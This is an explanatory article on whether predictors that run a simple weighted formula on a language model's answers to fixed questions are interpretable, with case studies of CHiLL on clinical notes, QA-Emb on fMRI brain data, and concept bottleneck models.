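# Whether features answered by an opaque language model make a predictor interpretable

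## What a predictor built on a language model's answers is, and what "interpretable" can mean

A predictor built on a language model's answers forecasts or classifies in two stages. First, a language model (a large neural network trained on text, like those behind chatbots) reads an input, such as a hospital note, and answers a fixed list of questions about it. The questions might include whether the patient lives alone or has missed appointments. Then a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, turns the answers into a prediction. Researchers have built such predictors for hospital records, credit files, news stories and recordings of brain activity, and a similar method works on images.

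The two-stage design responds to an old complaint about neural networks. A large network contains billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it gave one output rather than another, so such networks are often called "opaque" or "black boxes". A weighted sum of ten yes/no answers fits on an index card, and supporters of the design call the whole predictor interpretable for that reason. Critics reply that a black box still produces the answers. People want different things from an interpretable predictor, which explains much of the disagreement. This design can provide some of those things but not others.

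### The two stages

Write $x$ for the input. The answering model $g$ turns $x$ into a list of numbers, $g(x) = (g_1(x), \dots, g_k(x))$, one for each of the $k$ questions on the question list. Each number is an answer feature. The final rule $f$ turns the answer features into a prediction, so the predictor as a whole is $f(g(x))$. Where the outcome is yes or no, the final rule is usually a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted answers and squeezes the total into a probability:

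$$\text{logit} = b + w_1 g_1(x) + \dots + w_k g_k(x), \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{logit}}}$$

A fitting procedure searches for the intercept $b$ and weights $w$ that make the known outcomes of past cases most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. Fitting does not change the language model that answers the questions.

The answers can be hard or soft, and *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) tried both on hospital records. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If "yes" is the most probable word after the question, the hard answer is 1; otherwise it is 0. The soft answer is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Soft answers predicted better. In forecasting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, hard answers lowered the AUC (the chance that a predictor ranks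 a random positive case above a random negative one) by about 0.025. But soft answers are harder to read, since it is unclear what a 0.6 on "has a chronic illness" means about the patient. CHiLL cuts long notes into as many as four pieces, asks every question about each piece, and keeps the highest value for each question.

The formula $f(g(x))$ comes from an older design, the concept bottleneck model, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived for image recognition. The first stage is a neural network trained to estimate concepts that specialists already use, and the second stage predicts the target from those estimates alone. One dataset had 36,369 knee x-rays, and the models estimated ten graded findings, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis. The other had 11,788 photographs of birds, and the models estimated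 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to predict which of 200 species each bird belonged to. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the best versions had a root-mean-square error of 0.42 on a four-level scale, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, against 17.5% for the ordinary network.

Because every prediction passes through the concepts, a person can correct a concept's value, which is called an intervention. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that value, and the program runs the final rule again. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by putting in the true values for two of the ten findings, the error on the x-rays fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But the true values made predictions slightly worse in a variant they had trained to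 favour the arthritis grade heavily over the findings, because the numbers labelled with the findings no longer tracked them well.

Koh and colleagues needed labelled concepts for their training images. A language model removes that need because it will answer questions that nobody trained it on. But Koh and colleagues could also hold back some of their labels to measure how accurately their first stage estimated each concept, and use that accuracy to judge whether interventions would mean anything. A developer who skips the labelling can't measure this accuracy until somebody labels a sample by hand.

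### Where a language model can enter

A language model can propose the questions, answer them for the past cases used to fit the predictor, and answer them for each new case once the predictor is in use. In CHiLL, people choose the questions, and Flan-T5, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, answers them. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 proposes the questions and two smaller models answer them.

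Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both to write the questions and to answer them. Their program fits a logistic regression to the answers to ten questions, then gives the model the misclassified cases and the questions that contributed little, and prompts it for replacements. It repeats this for fifteen rounds, keeping a new list of questions only if it improves the predictions.

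Other designs use a large model only during training. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe image classifiers in which a vision-language model (one that takes pictures as well as text) labels the training images and a smaller network learns to reproduce the labels. Running only the smaller network after training saves money, but that network is also a black box.

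*Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) includes a method whose finished predictor contains no neural network. The method uses a language model to work out a weight for every short phrase in the training texts, then stores the weights in a dictionary. To classify a film review, the program looks up the phrases in it and adds their weights. A reader cannot see why "not very good" received its weight, but the weight is fixed, and the reader can check whether the phrase is in the review. This openness came with lower accuracy, 4 to 6 percentage points below that of a neural network trained for the task on four text-classification datasets.

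| Design | Source of the questions | Source of answers in training | Source of answers in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Specialists' existing concepts | People | A network trained on people's labels |
| McInerney and colleagues | People | Flan-T5 | Flan-T5 |
| Benara and colleagues | GPT-4 | Two smaller language models | The same two models |
| Butler and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
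| Image classifiers in Debole and colleagues | People or a language model | A vision-language model | Usually a smaller network |
| Phrase dictionary of Singh and colleagues | None; phrases from the texts | None; a language model helps set the weights | Dictionary lookup |

People disagree most about whether a predictor is interpretable when it must run the opaque language model again for each new prediction.

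### A worked example

In an invented example, a score predicts the risk that a patient returns to hospital within 30 days from a language model's answers to three yes/no questions. The score starts at an intercept of −2 and adds 0.8 if the patient lives alone, 1.2 if the patient has missed appointments, and 0.5 if the patient has started a new medication. For a patient whose answers are yes, yes and no, the logit is −2 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 0, and the predicted risk is 50%.

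Every part of that sum is visible. Three hard yes-or-no answers allow only eight results, from 12% when every answer is no to 62% when every answer is yes, and a nurse could list all eight on a card. A yes on missed appointments adds 1.2 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 3.3 whatever the other answers are.

Now suppose that the note records an appointment the clinic cancelled, and that the answering model counted it as one the patient missed. The second answer should have been no, which gives a logit of −2 + 0.8 = −1.2 and a risk of 23%. The misreading more than doubled the risk, to 50%. Someone who reads the note can find the mistake and correct it by an intervention, but someone who has only the three answers and the weights cannot. With soft answers, the same confusion might produce a 0.6 for missed appointments and a risk of 38%, which matches neither reading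 of the note.

The weight of 1.2 also needs careful interpretation, because the fitting procedure used only the answering model's answers about missed appointments. If the model regularly counts cancelled appointments as missed, 1.2 measures how strongly missed and cancelled appointments together are associated with readmission.

### Four things a reader may want

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers call models interpretable without saying what they mean, and asked that every such claim include a definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's distinctions.

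Lipton separates three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably converges to a single solution. Even a linear model is not simulatable if it has thousands of weights, or decomposable if its inputs are heavily engineered.

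Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sets a standard for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Rudin grants that no single definition of interpretability fits every field, but usually an interpretable model has a form constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects knowledge of the domain. Such a model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. Rudin argues against the alternative of building a second model to explain a black box after the fact. The second model must sometimes be wrong about the black box, because if it always matched, the black box would be unnecessary.

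Rudin also says that a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Both are usually true of a commercial language model on a company's servers. Running an open model locally, as McInerney and colleagues did, removes the secrecy, but the model is still too complicated to comprehend.

One of Rudin's examples of a good model is a five-item score for the risk of re-arrest. Each item, such as age at release or number of prior arrests, adds or subtracts one point, and a small table converts the total into a risk. The arithmetic is the same as in the readmission score, but the inputs differ because a clerk can copy an age and a count of arrests from a file.

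Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) wrote about those inputs in *The Need for Interpretable Features* and concluded that models are "only as interpretable as their features". They had shown child-welfare screeners how a linear model with more than 400 features worked. All the features were worded in plain language, yet they caused most of the screeners' confusion and distrust. The properties they list include whether users can read a feature, trace it to the raw data, and recompute it. They wrote the list for tabular data, and *xMICD* (2026) applies much the same list to medical codes.

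For a predictor of the form $f(g(x))$, these standards yield four different things that a reader may want.

The easiest kind of interpretability to provide is a final rule that people can read. With the list of questions and their weights, a reader can add up the score, see which answer mattered most, and notice a weight with an unexpected sign. But Lipton cautions that weights depend on which other features are in the model. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

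A reader may also want to check an answer against the input by reading the note and answering the question themselves. This requires no knowledge of language models, but it takes time and works only if the note can settle the question. McInerney and colleagues contrast asking whether a patient has an enlarged heart with asking whether the patient is at risk of death. The second question requires a prediction, so no line in the record can confirm or refute the answer.

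Knowing how the model arrived at an answer is a separate matter. It requires knowing which words in the note the answer depended on and whether another phrasing would have changed it. A model can give a right answer for a bad reason, as when it correctly marks a patient as living alone because the note mentions old age. The model can be asked for its reasons, but Butler and colleagues point out that the reasons it states may not reflect how it actually reached the answer.

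Finally, a reader may want to predict what the predictor will do with new inputs. From the card with eight results, a nurse can tell what $f$ will do with any set of answers. To predict $f(g(x))$ for next month's notes, which come from another ward and use different abbreviations, the nurse must also predict the answers. If the answers are faithful, meaning that each depends only on what its question means to a human reader, the nurse can predict them by answering the questions unaided. Otherwise, the nurse needs to know how the model tends to answer.

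### The claim and the objection

Butler and colleagues claim "end-to-end transparency", meaning that a practitioner can inspect the ten questions, the ten answers and the weights behind any prediction. Their best example uses credit files, where the questions became thresholds, such as whether the applicant's revolving debt burden is above 40 or whether the applicant has fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts. A loan officer can check each answer against the file, and the applicant can dispute it. This comes close to what Lipton, considering European rules on automated decisions, thought a useful explanation would need, namely clear reasoning from falsifiable propositions and some way to contest them and change the decision.

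When asked directly whether each applicant in the same files was risky, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 50.7% of the time. It labelled 81% of applicants as risky, although only half were. A logistic regression on the answers to ten questions was right 69.0% of the time.

The example is limited in two ways. First, ordinary code could make those threshold comparisons, so the answers are easiest to check where the language model is least needed. By contrast, a list for classifying emotions in the same study asks whether a comment has the structure of a rhetorical question "without interrogative intent", and careful readers could disagree about that. Second, the questions weren't needed to discover the lopsided verdicts, since counting the direct classifier's outputs would have been enough.

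The strongest form of the claim, however, is that it matters little that $g$ is a black box, because each answer is a statement about a document that other people can open. This argument does not rely on credit files. A mistake in the readmission score is a wrong answer to a particular question about a particular patient, so a person can correct it without changing anything else, whereas a mistake inside an end-to-end network cannot be named or located. Hospitals and courts already depend on human judgement, which, as Lipton remarks, is not transparent in any of the three ways either.

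Another argument concerns accuracy. Rudin holds that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data come with naturally meaningful features. Free text lacks such features, and Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, call language models a "natural bridge" because they can read raw data and describe it in interpretable terms. On this view, readers get a rule they can read and answers they can check, and can foresee the predictor's behaviour as far as the answers are faithful, while how the language model arrived at those answers is a question for engineers.

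The objection begins with Lipton's requirement that a decomposable model have interpretable inputs. The input to the readmission predictor is the note. The three answers are numbers that a neural network computes from it, and labeling them in plain language does not show what they depend on. According to Debole and colleagues, a decision becomes more opaque as the learned concepts move further from the meanings people give them. Accurate predictions are weak evidence that the concepts are sound, because in their tests image classifiers often predicted correctly from poor concepts. An answer may also carry information about the outcome beyond what its question asks for, a fault known as leakage.

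McInerney and colleagues raise much of this objection to their own method. They write that the inference behind each answer "remains opaque", and that if a question is too close to the outcome, the problem of explaining the prediction becomes one of explaining what in the record led to the answer.

Being free to check the answers is of little use if nobody has time to do it. Rudin describes COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. If 1% of the entries are mistyped, more than half of all forms contain at least one error. For a list of ten questions, if each answer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, 40% of cases contain a wrong answer. Finding those cases means reading the documents, which the language model was meant to make unnecessary. Typing errors tend to be random, but a language model may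 make the same mistake on every note that contains a particular phrase, so its errors may repeatedly affect the same kind of patient. Butler and colleagues accept that a miscalibrated answering model can corrupt otherwise transparent logic, and they ask developers to test the accuracy of the answers separately from the accuracy of the predictions.

Supporters and critics both assume that the language model must answer the questions faithfully. Benara and colleagues state this requirement for their method, and they describe a list of 29 questions as a human-readable description of their entire model. If the language model does answer faithfully, a reader who answers the 29 questions unaided has reproduced $g$, and the description is complete. Otherwise, the questions and their weights describe only $f$.

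## Predicting brain activity from 29 yes/no questions

Benara and colleagues built a model that predicts brain activity, and they call its list of 29 questions a description of the entire model. Their method is QA-Emb, short for question-answering embeddings (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text). This case favours supporters of such predictors because the researchers want to explain the brain, not the language model. The language model only labels the stories that people heard in a scanner, which research assistants could do if there were enough of them. An occasional wrong label need not matter much, and it harms no patient or loan applicant. The strength of this defence depends on what the researchers conclude from the labels.

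### From stories to brain responses

The recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nearby brain activity. Three people each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. The scanner divides each person's brain into about 100,000 small blocks, called voxels. The training stories cover 27,449 time points, and two other stories, with 639 time points, were used only for testing.

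At each word of a story, the answering model reads a ten-word window and answers every question about it. One window in the researchers' prompt is "he takes too long in there getting the pans from". A program then blends the answers for neighbouring windows to match the scanner's slower sampling rate, and adds delayed copies because blood flow takes several seconds to respond.

The final rule is a ridge regression, a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights. Training the predictor means finding the question list $Q$ that gives this regression the smallest error:

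$$\min_{Q}\ \min_{W}\ \sum_{t}\lVert y_t - W^{\top} g_Q(x_t)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the text around time point $t$, $g_Q(x_t)$ the answers to the questions in $Q$, $y_t$ the brain's response, $W$ the weights and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Finding the best $W$ for a given list of questions is routine, but Benara and colleagues had to approximate the best list because nobody can enumerate every possible yes/no question. They used six prompts to have GPT-4 write 674 questions. The prompts included instructions to draw on the neuroscience literature and to study example sentences from the stories. They then cut the list with an elastic net, a regression whose penalty pushes the weights of less useful features to exactly zero, so a stronger penalty leaves fewer questions.

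To save computation, the regression predicts 100 numbers that summarise a person's voxels, and a program converts these back into voxel responses. With 29 questions, at least four delayed copies of each answer and 100 outputs, the final rule has at least 11,600 weights per person. The sum for any one output is as simple as the readmission score, but nobody will work through all 100. Instead, readers look at one brain map per question, coloured by weight.

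### How well the answers predict

Benara and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual responses in each voxel during the test stories. With all 674 questions, the correlation averaged 0.116 over voxels and people. That was 26% higher than with Eng1000, an older interpretable method that describes a text by 985 numbers, each recording how its words co-occur with a particular word. It was 5% higher than with BERT, an early language model whose internal numbers have no plain meaning, and 7% lower than with the best predictor built on the larger LLaMA models. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings for Language Neuroscience by Asking LLMs Questions*, the version that Benara, Singh and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, gives the same figures and the same 29 questions, but their conference slides give the number of questions as 35.

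A correlation of 0.116 corresponds to just over 1% of the variance in a voxel's response. The correlation is low partly because fMRI is noisy and partly because the average includes regions that respond little to stories.

The comparisons with BERT and LLaMA also use the full list of 674 questions, which few people would read as an explanation. The published result for the readable list of 29 comes from one person. In that person, the short list reached a correlation of 0.122, slightly above the 0.118 for Eng1000, an older interpretable method with far more features. The full list and BERT, an opaque model, both reached about 0.14, so the short list was about an eighth less accurate than the full list.

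Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) closed that gap in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*. They started with 606 questions and kept 35 that were consistently useful. Across the three original people and five new ones, answers to those 35 questions predicted brain activity 12% better on average than LLaMA's internal numbers did. With only five stories to learn from, about 75 minutes of listening, the advantage was 43%.

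The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase examined these comparisons in an open review (2026). Nastase would accept that the questions predict about as well as LLaMA and are easier to interpret, but doubts that they predict better because they are interpretable. LLaMA was given only ten words at a time, which puts a model built for longer contexts at a disadvantage, and it still predicted clearly better than the questions for one of the three original participants. The 43% appears to be a rise from about 0.015 to about 0.025. Nastase also proposes a control in which the same selection procedure cuts LLaMA's numbers down to 35. If those 35 numbers did as well as the questions with little data, the advantage would come from having few features rather than from being interpretable.

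The 35 questions did less well on recordings from electrodes placed directly on the brain, which track activity much faster than fMRI. Singh and colleagues report that the questions roughly matched GPT-2 XL, an older language model, when combined with features describing the sound. Nastase points out that the questions alone were among the weakest predictors.

### Accurate predictions from different answers

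None of these correlations measures whether the answers are right. Benara and colleagues came close to testing this when they tried to save computing time. They trained a smaller network, RoBERTa, to imitate one of their answering models, LLaMA-3 8B, and to produce all 674 answers at once. On the test stories, 88.5% of RoBERTa's yes/no answers matched LLaMA's, but the average correlation with brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.111, and in one of the three people it rose slightly.

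RoBERTa and LLaMA-3 matched on 88.5% of answers, so they differed on about 77 answers for every ten-word window. If the same rate held for the list of 29 and the differences were independent, the two models would agree on the whole list for only about 3% of windows. It would be hard to tell the models apart from their predictive accuracy alone. The test also does not show which model was right where they differed, because it compared RoBERTa with LLaMA-3 and not with a person.

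Benara and colleagues explain that each prediction draws on many questions and many windows, which reduces the effect of any single error. This is a good defence of the predictor and, to some extent, of the maps. Suppose the right answer to a question is yes for half of the windows, and the answering model errs at random 11.5% of the time. In a regression on that question alone, the weight shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.115 = 77% of its proper value. It shrinks by the same proportion in every voxel, so the map gets fainter but its pattern stays the same.

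Errors that follow a pattern, like the cancelled appointments counted as missed, would change the map's shape. If the language model answered yes to the question about technical or specialised terminology whenever a number appeared, the map for that question would partly show responses to numbers, and more hours of stories would not correct it.

Benara and colleagues found an error of this kind when they tested language models on 54 collections of labelled texts, with questions such as whether a text contains irony or is about sports. The models were fairly accurate on average but did little better than chance on "Is the input about math research?" The texts that weren't about math research came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered yes for most of them, so their answers in effect indicated whether a text was quantitative science.

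The researchers say that their brain-scan questions are simpler and that the windows are much shorter than these texts, which averaged more than 50 words. But questions about short windows can also be hard to answer. Asked whether "he takes too long in there getting the pans from" mentions a specific place, one careful reader might say yes, because "in there" refers to a particular room, and another might say no, because the window doesn't name it. The list of 29 questions also includes "Is the sentence grammatically complex?", which has no clear answer for ten words from the middle of a sentence.

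The answering models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so their accuracies are out of date. Singh and colleagues expect wrong answers to become less of a problem as models improve, which is plausible for the chemistry texts. But a better model won't resolve what counts as mentioning a place unless the question defines it.

The answer features can also be fractions, even though the questions are yes/no. Benara and colleagues averaged the answers of two language models, under two versions of the prompt, so any disagreement produces a fraction. Each time point also blends five or six neighbouring windows, which produces more fractions. A value of 0.5 for "Does the sentence include dialogue?" might mean that the models disagreed about every window, or that they agreed and a conversation began halfway through. Averaging the models raised the correlation only slightly,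 from 0.112 for LLaMA-3 with the standard prompt to 0.116, and made the values harder to interpret.

In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) took the imitation of answers much further. Their method, CQG-MBQA, represents texts in general and uses no brain data. They objected that questions written the QA-Emb way are often generic, so the answer is yes for a large share of texts. Their program therefore sorts texts into clusters and prompts a language model for questions whose answer is yes for one cluster and no for its neighbours. In their toy example, a question about echolocation separates whales and dolphins from both sharks and giraffes, while "Does it live in water?" does not separate them from sharks and "Is it a mammal?" does not separate them from giraffes.

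A small classifier for each question then predicts the language model's answer from an opaque embedding of the text. The classifiers reproduced 96% of the answers. For 10,000 questions about 8.8 million articles, they cut the estimated cost from about $245,000 to $41. But the classifiers don't take the questions as input. Each one learns from about a thousand examples which texts tend to get a yes, so the question describes what the classifier has learned only to the extent that its predictions match the language model's answers.

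The number of questions is also an obstacle for readers. To see why two sentences count as similar, a reader has to go through every question answered yes for both. That meant an average of 449 questions with Sun and colleagues' method, compared with 1,467 for QA-Emb-style questions. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, arrange the questions in levels, so that one general question can replace several detailed ones. In their tests, performance peaked when the threshold for a yes was a predicted probability of only about 30%. They warn that if the threshold is too low, the program may record a yes where a person would answer no. Tuning a predictor for accuracy can therefore make its answers match a reader's understanding of "yes" less closely.

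### What a map of one question's weights can mean

Benara and colleagues rely more on the maps of the weights than on single answers. For the question about a physical environment or setting, the weights are high in the occipital place area and the retrosplenial cortex, which earlier experiments had linked to places. The map for grammatical complexity resembles the brain's known language network. The map for physical action, strongest in the right hemisphere, has little precedent, and the researchers suggest it may point to something new. The project's web page, Microsoft's *automated brain explanations*, presents the whole later model as 35 questions and a map of their weights, with no summary added afterwards.

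Using 29 named features is an improvement over opaque embeddings. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out that good predictions from a language model's thousands of internal features do not reveal which features the predictions depend on. With 29 named features, a researcher at least has candidates to examine.

A high weight on a question means that the voxel's response tends to be higher when the answering model outputs "yes" to that question, with the answers to all the other questions held fixed. This is a narrower claim than "this voxel represents places".

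Lipton's caution that weights depend on the other features applies here, because the questions overlap. One of the 29 asks whether the sentence "mentions" a specific location or place, and another asks whether it "references" one. These two rank last by average weight size, each at about 0.55 of the top question's. Ridge regression splits the weight between nearly identical features, so deleting one of the pair would shift most of its weight to the other, and location could climb from the bottom of the ranking to near the top. A reader who took the ranking as a list of what matters to the brain would be badly misled about places, the topic on which the maps agree best with earlier research. Three questions about dialogue overlap in the same way.

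Nastase raises a more general problem, which can be illustrated with two questions. Let $a$ be the answer about dialogue and $b$ the answer about places, and replace them with the mixtures $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Ridge regression on the mixtures makes exactly the same predictions, because this change rotates the features without altering the total penalty. However, the weights in each voxel are different, and so are the maps. Predictive accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer "dialogue" and "places" to the two mixtures. Researchers' preference for the original features comes from their own ability to say what those features mean. As an example of the resulting difficulty, Nastase points to the visual areas of people who were only listening to stories, which have positive weights for questions about feelings, textures and introspection. Although researchers can see these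 weights, it is still unclear what they mean for vision.

Topics also occur together in natural stories. Place names often come with directions, so a voxel that responds to one may receive weight for the other. Antonello, in *Language Models*, similarly warns that apparent evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words may come from the statistical structure of language, because neighbouring words carry information about each other. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) recommends that researchers report successful prediction separately from claims about what the brain computes.

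Singh and colleagues asked researchers in the field to rate how important each of their 35 questions would be for predicting brain responses. Ratings from the twelve who replied correlated only weakly with the measured ranking (0.31). The question about technical terminology predicted much better than they had expected. Singh and colleagues think this is because the concept is abstract and matches no well-known theory. But the answering model may also have answered yes to something broader than technical terms, as it did with mathematics, and the correlation with brain activity cannot distinguish between these explanations.

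### Testing the maps in new scans

Neuroscientists can check a predictor by writing new inputs and running the experiment again, which a hospital cannot easily do with a risk score. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) developed a method of doing this for opaque predictors. It finds the short phrases for which the predictor's output is highest for a voxel, and a language model sums them up in a label such as "food preparation". The language model then writes a story with a paragraph on that topic, and the same people read it in the scanner. Of 51 voxels tested in three people, 41 responded more strongly to the paragraph on their topic than to the others. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, and the researchers estimated that the most they could expect for most voxels was 0.4 to 0.7.

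Singh and colleagues used the procedure to test their 35 questions. They prepared two hours of stories, with each paragraph built around one question, and compared one person's responses with the weight maps. They reused scans from the earlier experiment where the topics matched. They also compared the maps across people and with published brain-imaging results.

| What the weight maps were compared with | Voxels | Mean correlation |
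|---|---|---|
| Published results, for the 27 questions with a matching keyword | Best-predicted 10% | 0.17 |
| The maps of the other two people | Not restricted to the best-predicted | 0.30 |
| New scans of one person | Whole cortex | 0.16 |
| New scans of the same person | Best-predicted 1% | 0.43 |

In the new scans, 33 of the 35 correlations across the whole cortex were positive, which is very unlikely by chance. But a correlation of 0.16 means that the old and new maps share less than 3% of their variance, although noise in both lowers the figure. Even in the best-predicted 1% of voxels, only 8 of the 35 questions gave a statistically significant result on their own. The maps are a fair guide to where some topics matter in well-predicted regions, but elsewhere they are hypotheses.

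The new scans also make the language model's part easier to check. A map for the list of 29 questions depends on about 4.5 million answers, 29 for each of some 154,000 windows, which is more than anyone will read. A language model also writes the new stories, but a researcher can read two hours of them and judge whether each paragraph is about its topic.

A successful test still leaves the label uncertain. One voxel received the label "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues think such a voxel more plausibly responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. A story about a birthday party should activate it in either case. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* therefore overstates the test by describing a region as lighting up only if the explanation is right. Distinguishing the two labels would require stories about weddings and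 reunions that don't involve birthdays.

Antonello and colleagues ran a contrast of this kind on three neighbouring regions that all respond to places, looking for topics that would activate one region but not the other two. Place names did this for the retrosplenial cortex. They found no such topic for the occipital place area, since stories about spatial positions and directions activated all three regions. Unappetising food did it for the parahippocampal place area. That label passed the test, but few neuroscientists would conclude that a region long associated with scenes exists to detect unappetising food.

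## Predicting diagnoses from a radiologist's questions

Single answers matter more in CHiLL, the method that McInerney and colleagues built for clinical notes, than in the brain maps, because a wrong answer that would average out over hours of podcast stories can decide the prediction for a patient. CHiLL is also a favorable case for the supporters' claim, since a radiologist on the team wrote most of the questions and later examined the fitted model.

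### Billing codes and X-ray reports

McInerney and colleagues tested CHiLL on four tasks. For three of them, Flan-T5 answered questions about notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. These tasks were to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital (from notes written in the first 48 hours), and which of 28 groups of diagnoses applied to the patient.

The team needed questions whose answers they could check, so they asked whether the patient had each of the conditions covered by the ten most common billing codes, which hospitals assign to diagnoses. They added two questions, "Does the patient have a chronic illness?" and "Is the condition life-threatening?" On readmission, the answers to the ten code questions agreed with the codes well above chance, though less closely than the predictions of models trained to assign codes. Some of the disagreement may come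 from errors in the codes, since hospitals don't code every condition accurately.

The fourth task used chest X-ray reports without the images. The radiologist wrote 105 questions a specialist would ask to sort the reports into twelve categories, such as edema (fluid in the lungs), fracture, or no finding. They ranged from "Does this patient have clear lungs?" to "Does this patient have a shmoo sign?" The last refers to a heart outline named after a cartoon character. An existing program, the CheXpert labeler, supplied the outcomes by searching the same reports for mentions of each category.

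| AUC of each predictor | Diagnosis groups | Readmission | Death in hospital | X-ray categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten billing codes | 0.798 | 0.645 | 0.697 | none available |
| Hard answers to all questions | 0.669 | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| Soft answers to all questions | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| Flan-T5 asked for the outcome outright | 0.711 | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |
| Weighted counts of 30,000 words | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |

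Switching from soft to hard answers lowered AUC by between 0.023 and 0.088, with the largest loss on death in hospital. That loss is not negligible, but a reader can judge hard answers right or wrong, and part of what soft answers add may be information beyond what their questions cover. Word counts predicted best in this table, though they had an unfair advantage on the X-ray reports because the labeler had derived the outcomes from the reports' wording. The word-count model also had 30,000 weights, too many for anyone to read. When the team allowed only 100 words, word counts predicted slightly worse than soft answers on every task.

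The X-ray questions had no billing codes to serve as a reference, so the radiologist answered them by hand for 50 reports. Flan-T5's soft answers matched the radiologist's much better than its answers to other questions had matched the billing codes. But McInerney and colleagues published these results only as a spread over all the questions, so readers can't look up how well Flan-T5 recognises a particular sign, such as fluid in the fissures of the lung. Fifty reports are also too few for rare signs, because a question has no AUC if the radiologist never answered yes to it.

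### Whether the weights match medical knowledge

The radiologist had also marked which questions should count in favour of each category. The team ranked the 105 questions by weight and computed how often a marked question ranked above an unmarked one, which is again an AUC. It averaged 0.67 over the twelve categories, so the weights matched the radiologist's marks better than chance but far from perfectly.

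The highest and lowest scores reflect the test as much as the model. Agreement was perfect, at 1.00, for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it), but the radiologist had listed only one question for that category, which was whether the patient has an enlarged cardiomediastinal silhouette. Without this category, the average is 0.64. Agreement was lowest for lung opacity, at 0.29. The radiologist had listed two questions for it, about blood and fluid in the air sacs. Questions about hazy, lobar and bilateral opacities were listed only under other categories, so it counted as a mistake when the model ranked them highly for lung opacity. McInerney and colleagues acknowledge that the lists were not exhaustive. The radiologist also judged some weights after the fitting, and found that most of the top fifteen for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, made sense.

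The weights that did not make sense are more informative. In the readmission model, coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries) was among the features that most raised the predicted risk. McInerney and colleagues thought this was implausible. They suspected that Flan-T5 had answered the question badly, because the condition was not a top feature when they fitted the same model to the billing codes. Without the codes, a reader could easily have accepted the weight, since heart disease is a believable reason to return to hospital.

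Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They described CT scans by their similarity to 376,194 phrases from radiology reports and fitted a linear predictor for each of 221 diagnoses. One phrase about calcified arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including urinary tract infection and major depression. They suggest that such phrases are proxies for age and general cardiovascular illness. Age alone would not explain the weight in CHiLL, because the billing code should then have received a large weight too. But Flan-T5 might have tended to answer yes for older and sicker patients, regardless of the state of their arteries.

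McInerney and colleagues left open whether experts should delete a feature like this. In the CT study, at least, removing implausible evidence did not reduce accuracy. When Wu and colleagues restricted 86 predictors to phrases with a recognised clinical link to the diagnosis, the mean AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 with all the phrases.

The weight on "apical lucency" was also odd, but probably not because of wrong answers. Apical lucency is a dark area at the top of a lung, a possible sign of pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. That air can make part of the lung collapse, which is called atelectasis, so a yes should raise the predicted chance of atelectasis. In the fitted model, a yes lowered it. McInerney and colleagues attribute this to reporting habits, since a radiologist who finds something as urgent as a pneumothorax may not look for the collapse it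 causes, or may not mention it. If they are right, the weight reflects what radiologists report but misrepresents how the two conditions are related in patients. The explanation is speculative, but a second radiologist could test it by checking the X-rays behind those reports for atelectasis.

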